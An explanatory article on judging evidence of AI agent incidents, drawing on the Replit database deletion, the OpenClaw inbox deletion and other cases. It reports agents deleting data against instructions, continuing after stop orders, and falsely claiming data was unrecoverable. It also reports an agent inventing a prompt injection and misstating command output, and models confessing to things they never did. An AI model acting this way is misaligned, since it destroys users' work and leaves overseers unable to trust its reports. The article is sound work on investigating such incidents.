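# Screenshots, shared sessions and full trajectories as evidence of AI agent incidents

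## What an agent incident leaves behind, and what a post has to prove

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading and changing files, running commands, querying a database or sending a message. An agent incident is an event in which an agent, acting through this software, does something harmful or contrary to instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines the term a little more narrowly, as an event involving agent use that directly or indirectly causes harm. The definition used here also covers cases where an agent ignores an instruction but causes no harm.

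Aviation and medicine have formal systems for reporting accidents and near-misses, but the public record of agent incidents is thinner. The main AI incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues point out that the entries lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools involved. Much of the rest of the record comes from users who post what happened to them. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts with an image or a chat link attached, to find AI systems that had acted covertly or against their users' intentions. They chose X partly because the Replit incident had surfaced there first.

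Such a post may show only a few lines of text. To judge it, readers need to know something about how an agent works and what else a real incident would have left behind.

### One step of an agent's work

The model inside an agent does not run anything itself. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the developer lists the available operations and the required format of their inputs. The model then outputs a tool call, which specifies an operation and its inputs. A separate program carries out the call, and whatever it sends back is the tool result.

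Suppose a user tells a coding agent on her laptop to tidy the folder `reports` by moving its files into `archive`. The agent software sends her instruction and the list of tools to the provider's servers. The model outputs a tool call for a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes): `cp reports/* archive/; rm -r reports`. This command is meant to copy the files into `archive` and then delete the original folder. The software runs it on the laptop. No folder called `archive` exists, so the copying fails, but the shell still deletes `reports` because commands joined by a semicolon run in turn even if the first one fails. The software then sends the shell's output to the provider as the tool result, together with the conversation so far. The model could now make another tool call, but it produces a closing message saying that the `reports` folder is tidy.

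A longer task repeats this loop, sometimes for dozens of actions. The provider's servers never touched the folder and received only an account, written by the user's own software, of what had happened to it. Anthropic does run a few tools itself, including web search and a code sandbox, and produces their results. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the web version of Claude Code, its coding agent, also runs whole sessions on virtual machines that the company manages. Who has first-hand knowledge of a command therefore depends on where the command ran.

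The model also receives more than the user's message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the software adds project instruction files and its own reminders, and that it summarizes a long conversation when space runs short. Instructions from early in the session can get lost in that summary. When a user complains that the agent ignored a rule she typed, the rule may no longer have been in the model's input when the agent issued the command.

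### The traces of one deletion

The text on the screen is the most visible trace of the lost folder, but it can be a small part of the evidence. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by saving an image of the disk after each action and comparing successive images. They found that with some model providers, OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as the final answer, while the reasoning and the details of tool use stay in a transcript on disk. A user of such a product might see the cheerful closing message but not the command.

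The session log holds much more. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a plain text file in the user's home directory. OpenClaw's transcripts pair each tool call with its result through a shared identifier, and the result includes the output, an error flag and a timestamp. For shell commands, it may also include the duration and the exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. In the invented case, the exit code would be 0, meaning success, because the shell reports the status of the last command on the line, and the deletion succeeded. The failed copy would appear only in the error text. Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, the manual page for a similar function in Google's terminal agent, recommends checking both the error output and the exit code.

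Claude Code deletes session logs after 30 days by default, though Willison (2025) published a setting that postpones the deletion. Users can also turn logging off entirely, so a missing log proves little. The transcripts are unencrypted and, according to Anthropic, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, which don't stop the laptop's owner from editing them. OpenClaw also keeps a separate runtime log, but it discards files older than 24 hours. Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering.

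Shell history, the list of commands previously typed at a terminal, does not reliably show whether an agent ran a command. According to GNU's *Bash History Facilities*, Bash, a widely used shell, keeps the last 500 commands by default and copies them to a file on exit. It saves the times only if the user has set a variable, and users can filter or modify the list. Whether the history includes an agent's commands varies by product. *Shell integration*, part of the documentation for the history recorder Atuin, warns that coding assistants often start non-interactive shells, which such recording can miss, so a command's absence does not show that the agent didn't run it. In *Agent mode should never change user's bash history*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user objected that the agent's commands were saved in the same history as the user's own, where pressing the up arrow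 and Enter could run a deletion again. An `rm` (delete) command in a shared history like that could have come from either the user or the agent.

Anyone at the laptop can also see that `reports` is missing and that `archive` never existed. Showing what `reports` used to contain is harder. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before changing it, but only when it makes the change with its own editing tools. A shell command bypasses this, so there would be no saved copy of the folder from before the deletion. The user would need a backup or a version control system such as Git.

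Two other traces can exist outside the laptop. The first is on the servers of the model provider, which received the instruction, produced the command and received the tool result. Anthropic keeps this data for 30 days on standard commercial accounts, though some enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep none. On consumer accounts, it keeps the data for five years if the user allows its use for improving models, and for 30 days otherwise. The second trace is a cloud provider's log, which exists only if the agent acted on something in the cloud, so there is none for a folder on a laptop. If `reports` had been in cloud storage, the hosting company might have an entry showing when it was deleted and by which account. But if the agent was using its user's credentials, the entry would show the user's name.

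### The five parts of an incident claim

Someone who posts "the agent deleted my folder" above an image is making several claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

1. The record is unaltered. Nobody has changed, added or removed text within what the post shows.
2. The record comes from the named product and model. These are separate facts: OpenClaw, for one, works with models from several companies, and a user can change the model in the middle of a session.
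3. The poster has left out nothing decisive, such as an earlier message that told the agent to delete whatever it had copied.
4. The harm occurred. `reports` is really gone, and no copy sits in a backup.
5. The agent's action caused the harm. The folder did not vanish because a synchronisation program removed it, or because the user deleted it an hour later.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways in which a posted transcript can mislead, and most of them fit this framework. A doctored screenshot is an altered record. A false or exaggerated description may invent the harm or its cause, or suppress the context. An experiment passed off as everyday use leaves out the set-up, which is decisive. The fourth is an ordinary error that a user presents as scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the user does not share. The user is then wrong about the motive, but all five parts of the claim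 can still be true. In the invented case, the agent destroyed the folder by joining two commands badly, without planning to destroy anything.

A poster can deceive in two ways, which call for different checks. A fabricated record shows an exchange or action that never took place, or has altered content. For example, the user could delete `reports` herself and then type a tool call into the session log with a text editor. A staged incident is a genuine record of behaviour that a person prompted, arranged or performed and then presented as spontaneous. For example, she could write in the project's instruction file that "tidy" means "delete", let the agent run, and post everything except that file. Checking the post for alterations would not reveal the staging, because every line would be authentic.

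A less obvious way to stage an incident is to falsify a tool result. The software on the laptop supplies the result, so a modified program could report that the folder had vanished when the user had only moved it. The model would reply to the false report, perhaps with an apology, and the provider's servers would store an accurate record of the exchange. That record would pass any test for alteration, even though no harm had occurred.

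### What each format contains

Posters can present the same event in formats that differ greatly in how much they include. In order of content:

- A cropped screenshot shows a few lines that the poster selected, perhaps only the closing message about the tidy folder.
- A full screenshot or a screen recording adds the surrounding window, which may show the user's instruction and the product's name. A recording also preserves the order in which things appeared.
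- A shared session link leads to a public web address at which the provider itself displays the stored conversation or agent session, often far more of it than fits on a screen.
- An exported session log is a file that the agent software writes or exports. It holds all or part of the trajectory, the ordered record of everything the model received and produced in one run, with tool calls and tool results.
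- A log with file states and outside records adds the content of the folder before and after the deletion, and records that someone other than the poster holds.

The order is only rough. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected both links to chat conversations and screenshots. They observe that the links give a much longer series of exchanges, while screenshots can capture agents working outside any chat window, and that posters often add commentary on what went wrong.

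### Three tests

Verification means checking that a record is unaltered and comes from the system it names. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, require that forensic findings withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute. They group investigators by what they can access. A model's owner can examine its weights and training data. A company that deploys someone else's model has the prompts, logs and tool calls. An outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs, so its conclusions are less certain. The reader of a post is also an outsider and has even less to go on, because the poster chose which inputs and outputs to show.

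Giving the same instruction to the same product does little to verify a post. Providers update models without notice, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify as an obstacle to reproducing behaviour. Gruber and Hilgert warn that identical inputs may leave different traces even when nothing has changed. The user's report of a missing folder could therefore be true even if a second agent moves the files correctly, and if that agent deletes them, the test shows only that such a deletion can happen.

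The test for detecting staging or fabrication is whether a format contains material that would expose a false story. Earlier messages and instruction files can reveal that someone arranged the incident, and timestamps and paired identifiers can expose a careless edit. This test is separate from verification because an authentic record may document a staged incident, and a text file that nobody can authenticate may still contain a contradiction that shows its story is false.

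Reconstruction means working out from the records which actions happened, in what order, and what caused the harm. Ezell and colleagues list the information needed: logs of the model's inputs, reasoning and actions; the exact version of the system; and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For the lost folder, an investigator would want the full command with its semicolon, the error message from the failed copy, and evidence that `archive` did not exist beforehand. These would make the mechanical cause clear, but it is harder to establish why the model produced that command. Gruber and Hilgert note that the recorded reasoning is partial and that OpenClaw does not store the complete input assembled for the model. They add that even a full set of inputs could not guarantee a single explanation.

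A format's richness (how much of the event it contains) is separate from its resistance to forgery (how hard it is for the poster to change the content unnoticed). An exported session log can include every tool call and still be an editable text file on the poster's own disk. A shared session link may omit much of that detail, but the provider displays it from its own servers. Publishing more of a log doesn't make it harder to forge, because the extra pages come from the same disk. Corroboration has to come from a second record outside that disk, one that the poster and the agent could not both have written.

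## Screenshots, and the agent's confession they usually show

Screenshots posted about agent incidents often show the agent's reply after the user has asked about harm that has already happened. The reply tends to be long and remorseful. News reports call this kind of message, in which an agent admits to an action afterwards and explains it, a confession. The image may not be a true copy of what the screen displayed, and even if it is, the agent's text may be false.

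### What the image keeps and what it drops

A screenshot is an image of part of a screen at one moment. Suppose the user from the earlier example, whose agent deleted her `reports` folder after a copy command failed, posts a screenshot of the agent's apology. Her instruction to tidy the folder has probably scrolled out of view, along with anything she typed before it. Even a careful user can't capture the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product's maker places before the conversation) or the project files that the software adds to the model's input, because these normally never appear on the screen.

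Agent software also tends to fold a command's output to a line or two. Here the folded part would hold the error message from the failed copy, which explains the accident. Times, if shown at all, are coarse. A messaging app gives only hours and minutes, so a reader can't tell whether a command ran two seconds or fifty seconds after an order to stop. The model's name may be in a menu that the user never opened, and some products use more than one model. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reported that the coding agent in the Replit case, discussed below, ran on a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so a chat message alone would not reveal which model had produced it.

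A poster can show more than a crop or a single window with a scrolling capture, in which software joins several screenfuls into one tall image. The image can reach back to the first message of the conversation. The joins are a weakness, because a line missing at one of them may be due to a harmless software fault or to someone cutting out a message. Folded output also stays folded in the image unless the user opened it first.

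A screen recording can show more than the other captures, because the user can expand collapsed output, open the menu that names the model and reload the page while recording. A recording of the incident itself would also preserve the pauses between events. But people who expect no trouble have no reason to record, so most recordings will probably start after the damage and show text that is already there. Like the other captures, a recording copies only what the interface displayed.

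### Fabricated screenshots

People can fabricate a screenshot in three ways. They can edit the text of a web page in their own browser before capturing it. The false words then appear in the product's own typeface and layout, and a test for retouching finds nothing because nobody retouched the image. They can also alter the pixels of a finished screenshot, for example by covering a line, which may leave mismatched letters or uneven compression. Or they can use an image generator or a program that imitates a chat window to create a picture of a conversation that never took place.

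Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to keep such images out of their survey of posts on X by having a language model judge how plausible each report was. They concede that some inauthentic reports may remain. This filter is weak against careful forgers, because they try to make their reports plausible.

Information about where an image came from helps with part of the problem. It can be stored as metadata, which is data in the file alongside the picture, or as a watermark, a pattern in the pixels that software can detect. Metadata is easily lost, because a screenshot of an image is a new file without the original's metadata, and a social media platform may not keep the metadata in the copy it shows readers. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, but it can identify only images from generators that add one. Someone can forge a screenshot without an image generator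 by altering the text of a page in a browser, so a clean result from a watermark detector is no evidence against that kind of forgery.

### The food-delivery hoax

A January 2026 hoax unrelated to agents shows what a watermark check can contribute and how much depends on other checks. The reporter Casey Newton describes it in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. An anonymous Reddit user, who claimed to be a software engineer at an unnamed delivery app, wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and withheld well-paid orders from those who seemed most in need of work. The post gained 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views.

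That screenshot may well have been an accurate copy. The Reddit post existed, but examining the image could not have shown whether the post's accusations were true.

Newton contacted the poster and asked for proof of identity. The poster sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred and, the next morning, an 18-page document full of charts and formulas, supposedly from an Uber research group. Newton admits the document fooled him at first. It supported every allegation in the post, including some about evading regulators that had no obvious place in a technical paper on system design.

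Newton began to have doubts when he asked for a current or former colleague who could explain the document, and the source replied, "Not really." Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, the watermark Google embeds in images its models produce. The result was that "most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI." When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source said goodbye and later deleted his account on the messaging app Signal. A former engineer at a ridesharing company also read the document and found mistakes in it. He explained that such companies describe their experiments in narrowly focused papers and don't put plans for exploiting workers in writing. Other readers had noticed that the original post was in much better English than its author's replies.

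The watermark was the strongest single piece of evidence, and it had survived at least one transfer, since the badge reached Newton through Signal. But it applied only to the badge. If the hoaxer had used a generator without Google's watermark, he would have passed that test, and the case against him would have depended on the engineer's reading and his refusal to identify himself. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied the allegations, but this added little because a guilty company would have denied them too.

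Platformer's account also bears on long agent transcripts. Newton writes that for most of his career the document would have seemed credible largely because of the work it must have taken, and that a hoaxer can now generate one in minutes. Length and technical detail are now weak evidence that a record is genuine. They still give an expert more to test, and the hoaxer's post was hard to refute until he tried to support it.

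### The Replit case

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the agent on Replit, a browser-based platform for building software. He was "vibe coding" (describing the program he wanted in ordinary language and letting the AI write the code) and posted about it daily on X. On July 18 he posted that Replit had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

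Lemkin's screenshots showed a conversation after the deletion. Hackaday's *Vibe coding goes wrong as AI wipes entire database* (2025) quotes an early message in which the agent wrote, "The system worked when you last logged in, but now the database appears empty." According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin later asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and listed its offences. It wrote that it had lost data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and, when Lemkin asked for a score, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. It also told him he could not get the data back.

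At first, reporters had little besides these images, and some worded their accounts cautiously. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) described what "appear to be Replit messages", and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* referred to "what appeared to be screenshots". The Stack noted that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

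Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on July 20. He wrote on X that the agent had "deleted data from the production database", meaning the live database rather than a development copy, and called this unacceptable. His statement is far better evidence than the screenshots, because his company ran the platform on which the deletion took place and he had strong commercial reasons to deny the story if he could. But the statement left the details open, and NDTV reported that he also promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

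The claims in the screenshots did not all fare equally well:

| Claim | Basis in the screenshots | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted production data | Agent's admission | Masad confirmed it |
| It did so against a code freeze | Agent's admission, with a rule it quoted from a project file | Lemkin gave the same account, and Masad acknowledged the "code freeze" complaint |
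| The loss covered 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | Agent's figures | SaaStr repeated them without describing a separate count |
| The deletion destroyed "months of work" | Agent's words | Lemkin had been building with Replit for about nine days |
| The agent "panicked" | Agent's words | None |
| Nobody could recover the data | Agent's words | Lemkin recovered it |

The last claim did the most harm while Lemkin believed it. On July 19 he posted a correction, which The Register quotes: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." A rollback returns a project to an earlier saved state. *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, an account from his company, SaaStr, confirms the recovery and adds that the agent's false statement nearly prevented it.

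Accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered it "manually", while SFist reported that Replit had confirmed a restore from backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". These may be loose descriptions of the same procedure, and nobody disputes that the data was recovered. Yet on July 23, four days after Lemkin's correction, Hackaday repeated the agent's false claim as fact, telling readers that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

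Anyone could have checked that sentence at the time, because The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered "any database changes". The agent may have lacked this information. According to TechTarget, Masad said it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". On August 1 Replit (2025) announced that the agent now had direct access to the full documentation, which fits his explanation.

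According to the same Replit documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback also discards later "AI conversation context". Replit's more recent documentation still includes the conversation history in what a checkpoint, or saved state, preserves and a rollback restores. If Lemkin's rollback worked as described, it could have removed the messages about the deletion from his workspace, while his screenshots remained on X. Replit may have kept its own copy, but a user in this position should export the conversation before restoring the data.

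Some of the worst accusations in the case remain unsettled, including SaaStr's claim that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. The agent's early message about an empty database reads like feigned ignorance, but the agent could have written it in good faith if its input no longer included the destructive command. Lemkin's post at that moment asked whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now", which suggests that he had come back to the project after a break. The full session would show what was in the agent's input when it wrote its message.

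The number of warnings against changing code during the freeze is similarly uncertain. SaaStr counts eleven, in capital letters. In The Register's report, Lemkin's remark that he told the agent eleven times comes just after a description of a database full of fictional people, so he may have meant his orders not to invent data. The freeze was also weaker than the confession implied. The agent called it a "protection freeze that was specifically designed to prevent" such damage, which suggests a technical lock, but Lemkin had only asked for a freeze in words, and SaaStr explains that Replit had no way to enforce one.

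### Why a confession is weak evidence

A language model generates its reply from the text in its input. When a user asks why it deleted a database, it has no separate store of past motives, so it produces an explanation that fits the conversation so far. The model can restate the command and the tool result correctly if they are still in the input, but it can also produce a fluent explanation when the input contains only the user's accusation.

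Lemkin's question already included the deletion, its extent, the lack of permission and the freeze, so the agent's yes added nothing. The mood of the conversation may also matter. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had berated the agent and asked it to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. A model under that kind of pressure is in effect receiving instructions about the tone and content of its answer.

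AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* shows ChatGPT apologising for things it had never done. The blogger opened new conversations with no history and accused it of various mistakes, such as recommending a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and explained where its judgement had gone wrong. When she accused it of having told her to plant radishes too late, it accepted the blame and said it had given generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. This example is the most instructive because a reader who saw only the reply would have no reason to doubt it. A handful of chosen examples can't show how often models accept false accusations, but these do show that a model can explain in detail a mistake it never made.

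The strength of a confession as evidence depends on how much more likely the agent is to confess when the event happened than when it did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent asked a leading question confesses in 95 of 100 cases where it deleted the data and in 90 of 100 where it did not. A reader who started at even odds should then put the probability of a deletion at 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%. If the question is open, such as "What happened to this table?", and the session's tool results are still in the agent's input, false confessions should be rarer and a confession would be stronger evidence.

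An agent's denial deserves no more trust than its confession. In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user alleged that Google's terminal agent had deleted a folder named after Claude, a competitor's model. He offered "full screenshots of the entire interaction" as evidence, in which Gemini denied any rivalry. When another user suggested sharing screenshots and logs with the developers, he replied that he did not own the machine where the deletion had happened, only the one where Gemini "denied hating claude". Even if genuine, his screenshots would have shown a conversation on a different computer, with a model that probably had no record of the deletion.

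Agents can also report incidents without being accused of anything. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up* (therealjhuber), a developer called Jeff describes a long session with Claude Code on May 30, 2026. At 02:37 the agent wrote in the description of a proposed code change that it had found a prompt injection (text planted in material that a model reads, to make it follow an outsider's orders) while reading a documentation file. Two minutes later it withdrew the claim, after a search for suspicious strings had found nothing.

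At 02:51 the agent repeated the claim, this time giving the exact wording of the malicious command and saying it was in a different file, which held the output of a code review. It asked Jeff how to proceed, and he chose to investigate. He then asked whether the attack was real or a hallucination. The agent replied that it had invented the attack and that a search of both review files had returned no matches. Soon afterwards, in a handover document for which Jeff had expressly forbidden hallucinations, it wrote that a command had returned a bogus list of numbers, when the command had returned an empty list.

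The retraction is also a self-report, and it answered a question that offered hallucination as one of two options. The file search makes the retraction more credible because anyone with the files could repeat it. But the agent ran that search, and it also extracted the quotations for therealjhuber's post from its own transcript. The case would be stronger if Jeff had run the search himself and published the command with its output. The evidence still favours the view that the agent invented the attack, partly because it placed the attack in different files in different tellings.

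### What a confession can still be good for

Investigators can use a confession as a list of things to check. The agent in the Replit case quoted a rule from a file called `replit.md`, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and attributed the loss to a database push, a command that applies a project's table definitions to a live database. Someone with access to the project could open the file, search the logs for the command and count the restored records. Lemkin's own posts are enough to contradict the claim about "months of work", unless he had spent months gathering the records before he came to Replit. Other confessions also contain details to check. The one in lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* lists the safety rules that the agent had broken.

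A correct quotation from a rule shows that the model could read the rule when it wrote the confession, but not that it still had the rule in its input at the time of the deletion. The model may have been able to quote the rule because the file was in its input or because the user had just repeated it.

Statements about motive are much less useful to an investigator. No log entry corresponds to "panicked", yet the word spread further than the details that could be checked. SaaStr used it, in quotation marks, to explain why the agent ran destructive commands after seeing empty query results. Fortune reported that the agent had admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries". The logs could show whether queries came back empty just before the deletion. If they did, that would be a real clue to the cause, but the panic would still be a figure of speech that the model had learned from human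 excuses.

Lemkin drew a similar lesson, telling Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database" and would have found out that it was wrong. He probably meant that the agent was wrong to say the loss was permanent, not that it was wrong about the deletion itself, which Masad had confirmed.

### The OpenClaw inbox

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that OpenClaw had begun deleting her inbox and that she could not stop it from her phone. She had to run to the computer it was working on. Her screenshots show part of the incident as it happened, as well as the agent's confession.

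Willison (2026) describes one of the images. Yue asks at 6:00 PM what is going on, then writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Between her messages, the agent posts the commands it is executing, along with comments such as "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". If the image is genuine, the agent almost certainly kept issuing commands for minutes after she told it to stop.

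PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* raised the possibility that none of it was real, because its reporter found it odd that Yue had never sent the word "stop" by itself. But Yue posted under her own name, and the story embarrassed her professionally. She called it a "rookie mistake". These facts make it less likely that the story was invented, but they don't authenticate the image.

Willison's description doesn't include the original instruction. Yue's post paraphrased it as "confirm before acting", and she gave the wording only when someone on X asked for it. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the automatic summarizing of a long conversation, and that her instruction got lost. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment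 director* describes the same mechanism and notes that she had given the instruction in the main chat, where compaction could affect it.

This is plausible, and the agent's confession probably doesn't contradict it. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the exchange that followed. Yue wrote to the agent that she had asked it not to act on anything until she approved, and asked whether it remembered. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent could not have remembered an instruction that had vanished during compaction, but Yue's question had just restated the rule. The model could therefore agree with it whether or not the original had survived, so the confession supports neither account.

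Compaction would explain only why the deletions began. Yue's later orders to stop were short and recent, so the agent may have failed to obey them for a different reason. A reply on X quoted by PC Gamer claims that the word "stop" aborts whatever OpenClaw is doing, and that a user should repeat it if several tasks are queued. Commenters cited by Tom's Hardware also said that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" message. None of Yue's messages in the image consists of that word alone, so the software may have treated them as ordinary chat, perhaps holding them until the current task had finished. In that case the model would not have received them in time. It is also possible that the model received them and carried on. A reader cannot tell from the screenshots whether the software failed to deliver the messages in time, which would be a design fault, or the model disobeyed them.

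The session transcript on Yue's computer could help separate them, since it would record the order of her messages, the tool calls and their results. It might not settle the question of compaction. OpenClaw does not keep the model's complete input, so the transcript may not show how much of her instruction was left when the agent sent the first command.

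## Shared session links hosted by the provider

The easiest way to forge a screenshot is to edit the page in one's own browser before capturing it. A shared session link rules this out because anyone who opens it receives the conversation from the provider's server. Depending on the product and what the poster chose to share, the link may also show the whole conversation, including an instruction that had scrolled off the screen.

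### From the share button to the public page

To share a ChatGPT conversation, a user selects "Share", reviews a preview and creates a link. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. Later messages stay private until the user selects "Update link". Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* describes a similar snapshot for Claude. Google's Gemini links also show the chat as it stood when the user created the link, even if the user later edits or continues it.

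A snapshot that the user can update is not a permanent record, because people who open the link on different days may read different versions of the same conversation.

The snapshot may also include only part of the conversation. Gemini users can publish one prompt with its response, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* says that the share button on an individual response limits the link to that response. A link to a confession alone could omit the leading question before it, just as a cropped screenshot could.

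A shared link might also leave out a user's other attempts at the same request. In some chat products, a user can rewrite an earlier message and get a new reply, which splits the conversation into branches. OpenAI does not specify which branch a shared link shows, though the user can check the preview before publishing. In Claude Code, a user can fork certain sessions from an earlier message, which opens a new session while the original continues. A user could therefore try the same request ten times and share the one attempt in which the agent misbehaved, and the page might look like a single uninterrupted conversation.

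The person who created a link can withdraw it at any time. A ChatGPT link also disappears if its creator deletes the conversation or the account, and a Gemini link disappears if any part of the shared chat is deleted.

### What the pages contain

For agent incidents, the most important difference is whether a reader can see the tool calls and their results. Claude's ordinary chat can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to software and data. Anthropic hides the raw data these tools return on the shared page. If Claude deleted records through such a connection, a reader would see Claude's description of what happened but not the data the tool returned.

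Shared sessions from coding agents tend to include more. Claude Code offers two kinds of hosted session. In a cloud session, commands normally run on Anthropic's machines. With Remote Control, they run on the user's computer, but Anthropic stores the transcript, including tool activity, on its servers. Users can share either kind by link, and the page loads the latest state of the session.

Other companies host sessions too. Warp, which makes a terminal with built-in agents, can show prompts, tool use and terminal output on one page. Craft publishes conversations from its Craft Agents software as read-only web pages. A Mintlify-hosted copy of the documentation for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, describes shared pages with tool records, timestamps, the model's name and file changes.

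In the table, "not listed" means the company's description doesn't mention the item, though it may still appear. The Claude Code row describes the stored transcript.

| Product | Tool calls and results | Reasoning | Attached files | Model name | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Not listed | Not listed | Can appear | Not listed | Not listed |
| Claude chat | Raw MCP data hidden | Not listed | Left out | Not listed | Not listed |
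| Gemini | Not listed | Not listed | Uploaded images appear | Not listed | Not listed |
| Claude Code | Tool activity | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Warp | Tool use and terminal output | "Thinking states" | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Craft Agents | Both appear | Not listed | Left out | Appears | Not listed |
| OpenCode | Tool records appear | Not listed | Not listed | Appears | Appear |

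Even a detailed page can lack the earlier part of a conversation. If a Remote Control user switches to an older conversation, the connected web page receives the new messages but not the earlier ones. An instruction from the day before could therefore be missing even if nobody hid it.

After a long cloud session is compacted, Anthropic keeps the original messages readable on the session's page, so a reader may see an instruction that the model by then had only in summary, or not at all. Devices connected through Remote Control also show where in the conversation compaction took place. A marker like that would have helped in the case of Summer Yue's inbox by showing whether compaction came between her instruction and the first deletion, though not what the summary had kept.

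OpenCode also has a setting that shares sessions automatically. A user who always leaves it on publishes each session before anyone knows whether something will go wrong, so she can't choose to share only the dramatic ones, but she can still withdraw those that make her look careless.

### The claim that links "cannot be doctored or faked"

Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat shared links as highly reliable evidence because, they write, the links "cannot be doctored or faked". Their list of authenticity risks includes only one kind of fake transcript, doctored screenshots.

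They were writing about links from chat products, and they are mostly right about the stored text of those chats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let users choose what to share, but none of their help pages describes a way to rewrite the model's replies on a shared page. To change those replies, a forger would need the company's help or a way into its systems, which is much harder than editing a page in a browser.

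The claim does not hold for every company that hosts sessions. SpecStory's *Share a session* describes a service for publishing coding sessions, where a session's owner can rename, hide or delete exchanges. Visitors don't receive hidden exchanges. The user who lost her `reports` folder could hide the message in which she told the agent to delete it, and the remaining text would still be genuine.

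A shared link's value as evidence also depends on how the conversation reached the host. Craft Agents uploads the conversation when the user clicks the share button. If the user can alter it on her own computer first, the host will display the altered version. Warp publishes sessions of agents made by other companies, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to its guide to those agents. Warp can confirm what its own software captured, but it didn't run the model. It also lets collaborators steer a shared session, so the poster may not have typed every instruction on the page.

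A poster can get false text onto a page hosted by the model provider without altering anything, by asking the model to write it. The blogger who accused ChatGPT of giving her bad advice about radishes could have shared a link to its apology. The page would have been authentic even though ChatGPT never gave the advice. A link to the full conversation would at least show her accusation, but a link to the reply alone could leave it out.

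A person who posts a shared link cannot easily change the words that the chat provider has stored. They can still choose which of those words to publish, replace the snapshot later, or prompt the model to produce the words they want.

### What the host can vouch for

A shared session page on the provider's site is good evidence that the provider's server holds the text as a conversation with its product. It therefore supports the claims that the record is unaltered and comes from the named product, but it shows which model was used only if the page names it.

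The host does not vouch that the poster left out nothing decisive. The model may have received material that no visitor sees:

- Custom instructions and memory. OpenAI states that shared scheduled tasks (jobs that ChatGPT runs at set times) leave out the creator's custom instructions and saved memories. Its list of what a shared conversation can include mentions neither. A hidden instruction is one way to stage an incident.
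- The instructions of a customised assistant. Google calls its version a Gem, and the user decides whether to publish the Gem's instructions with the chat.
- Attached files. Claude's public pages omit them, so the order to delete could be in a document that only the user and the model have seen.
- Earlier sessions, in which the user may have agreed to the deletion or told the agent to remember a rule.

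Ezell and colleagues also include possible causes of an incident on the developer's side, such as the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). In one of their examples, an agent fails to correct a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. A conversation page alone might not reveal that kind of fault.

Hosting by the provider also doesn't prove that the harm happened. With Remote Control, the tool results come from the user's own computer, where she could have falsified them. A cloud session is stronger evidence of the harm because Anthropic's infrastructure normally runs the commands. But if the agent used the session to reach an outside database, the shared page doesn't show what that database contains today.

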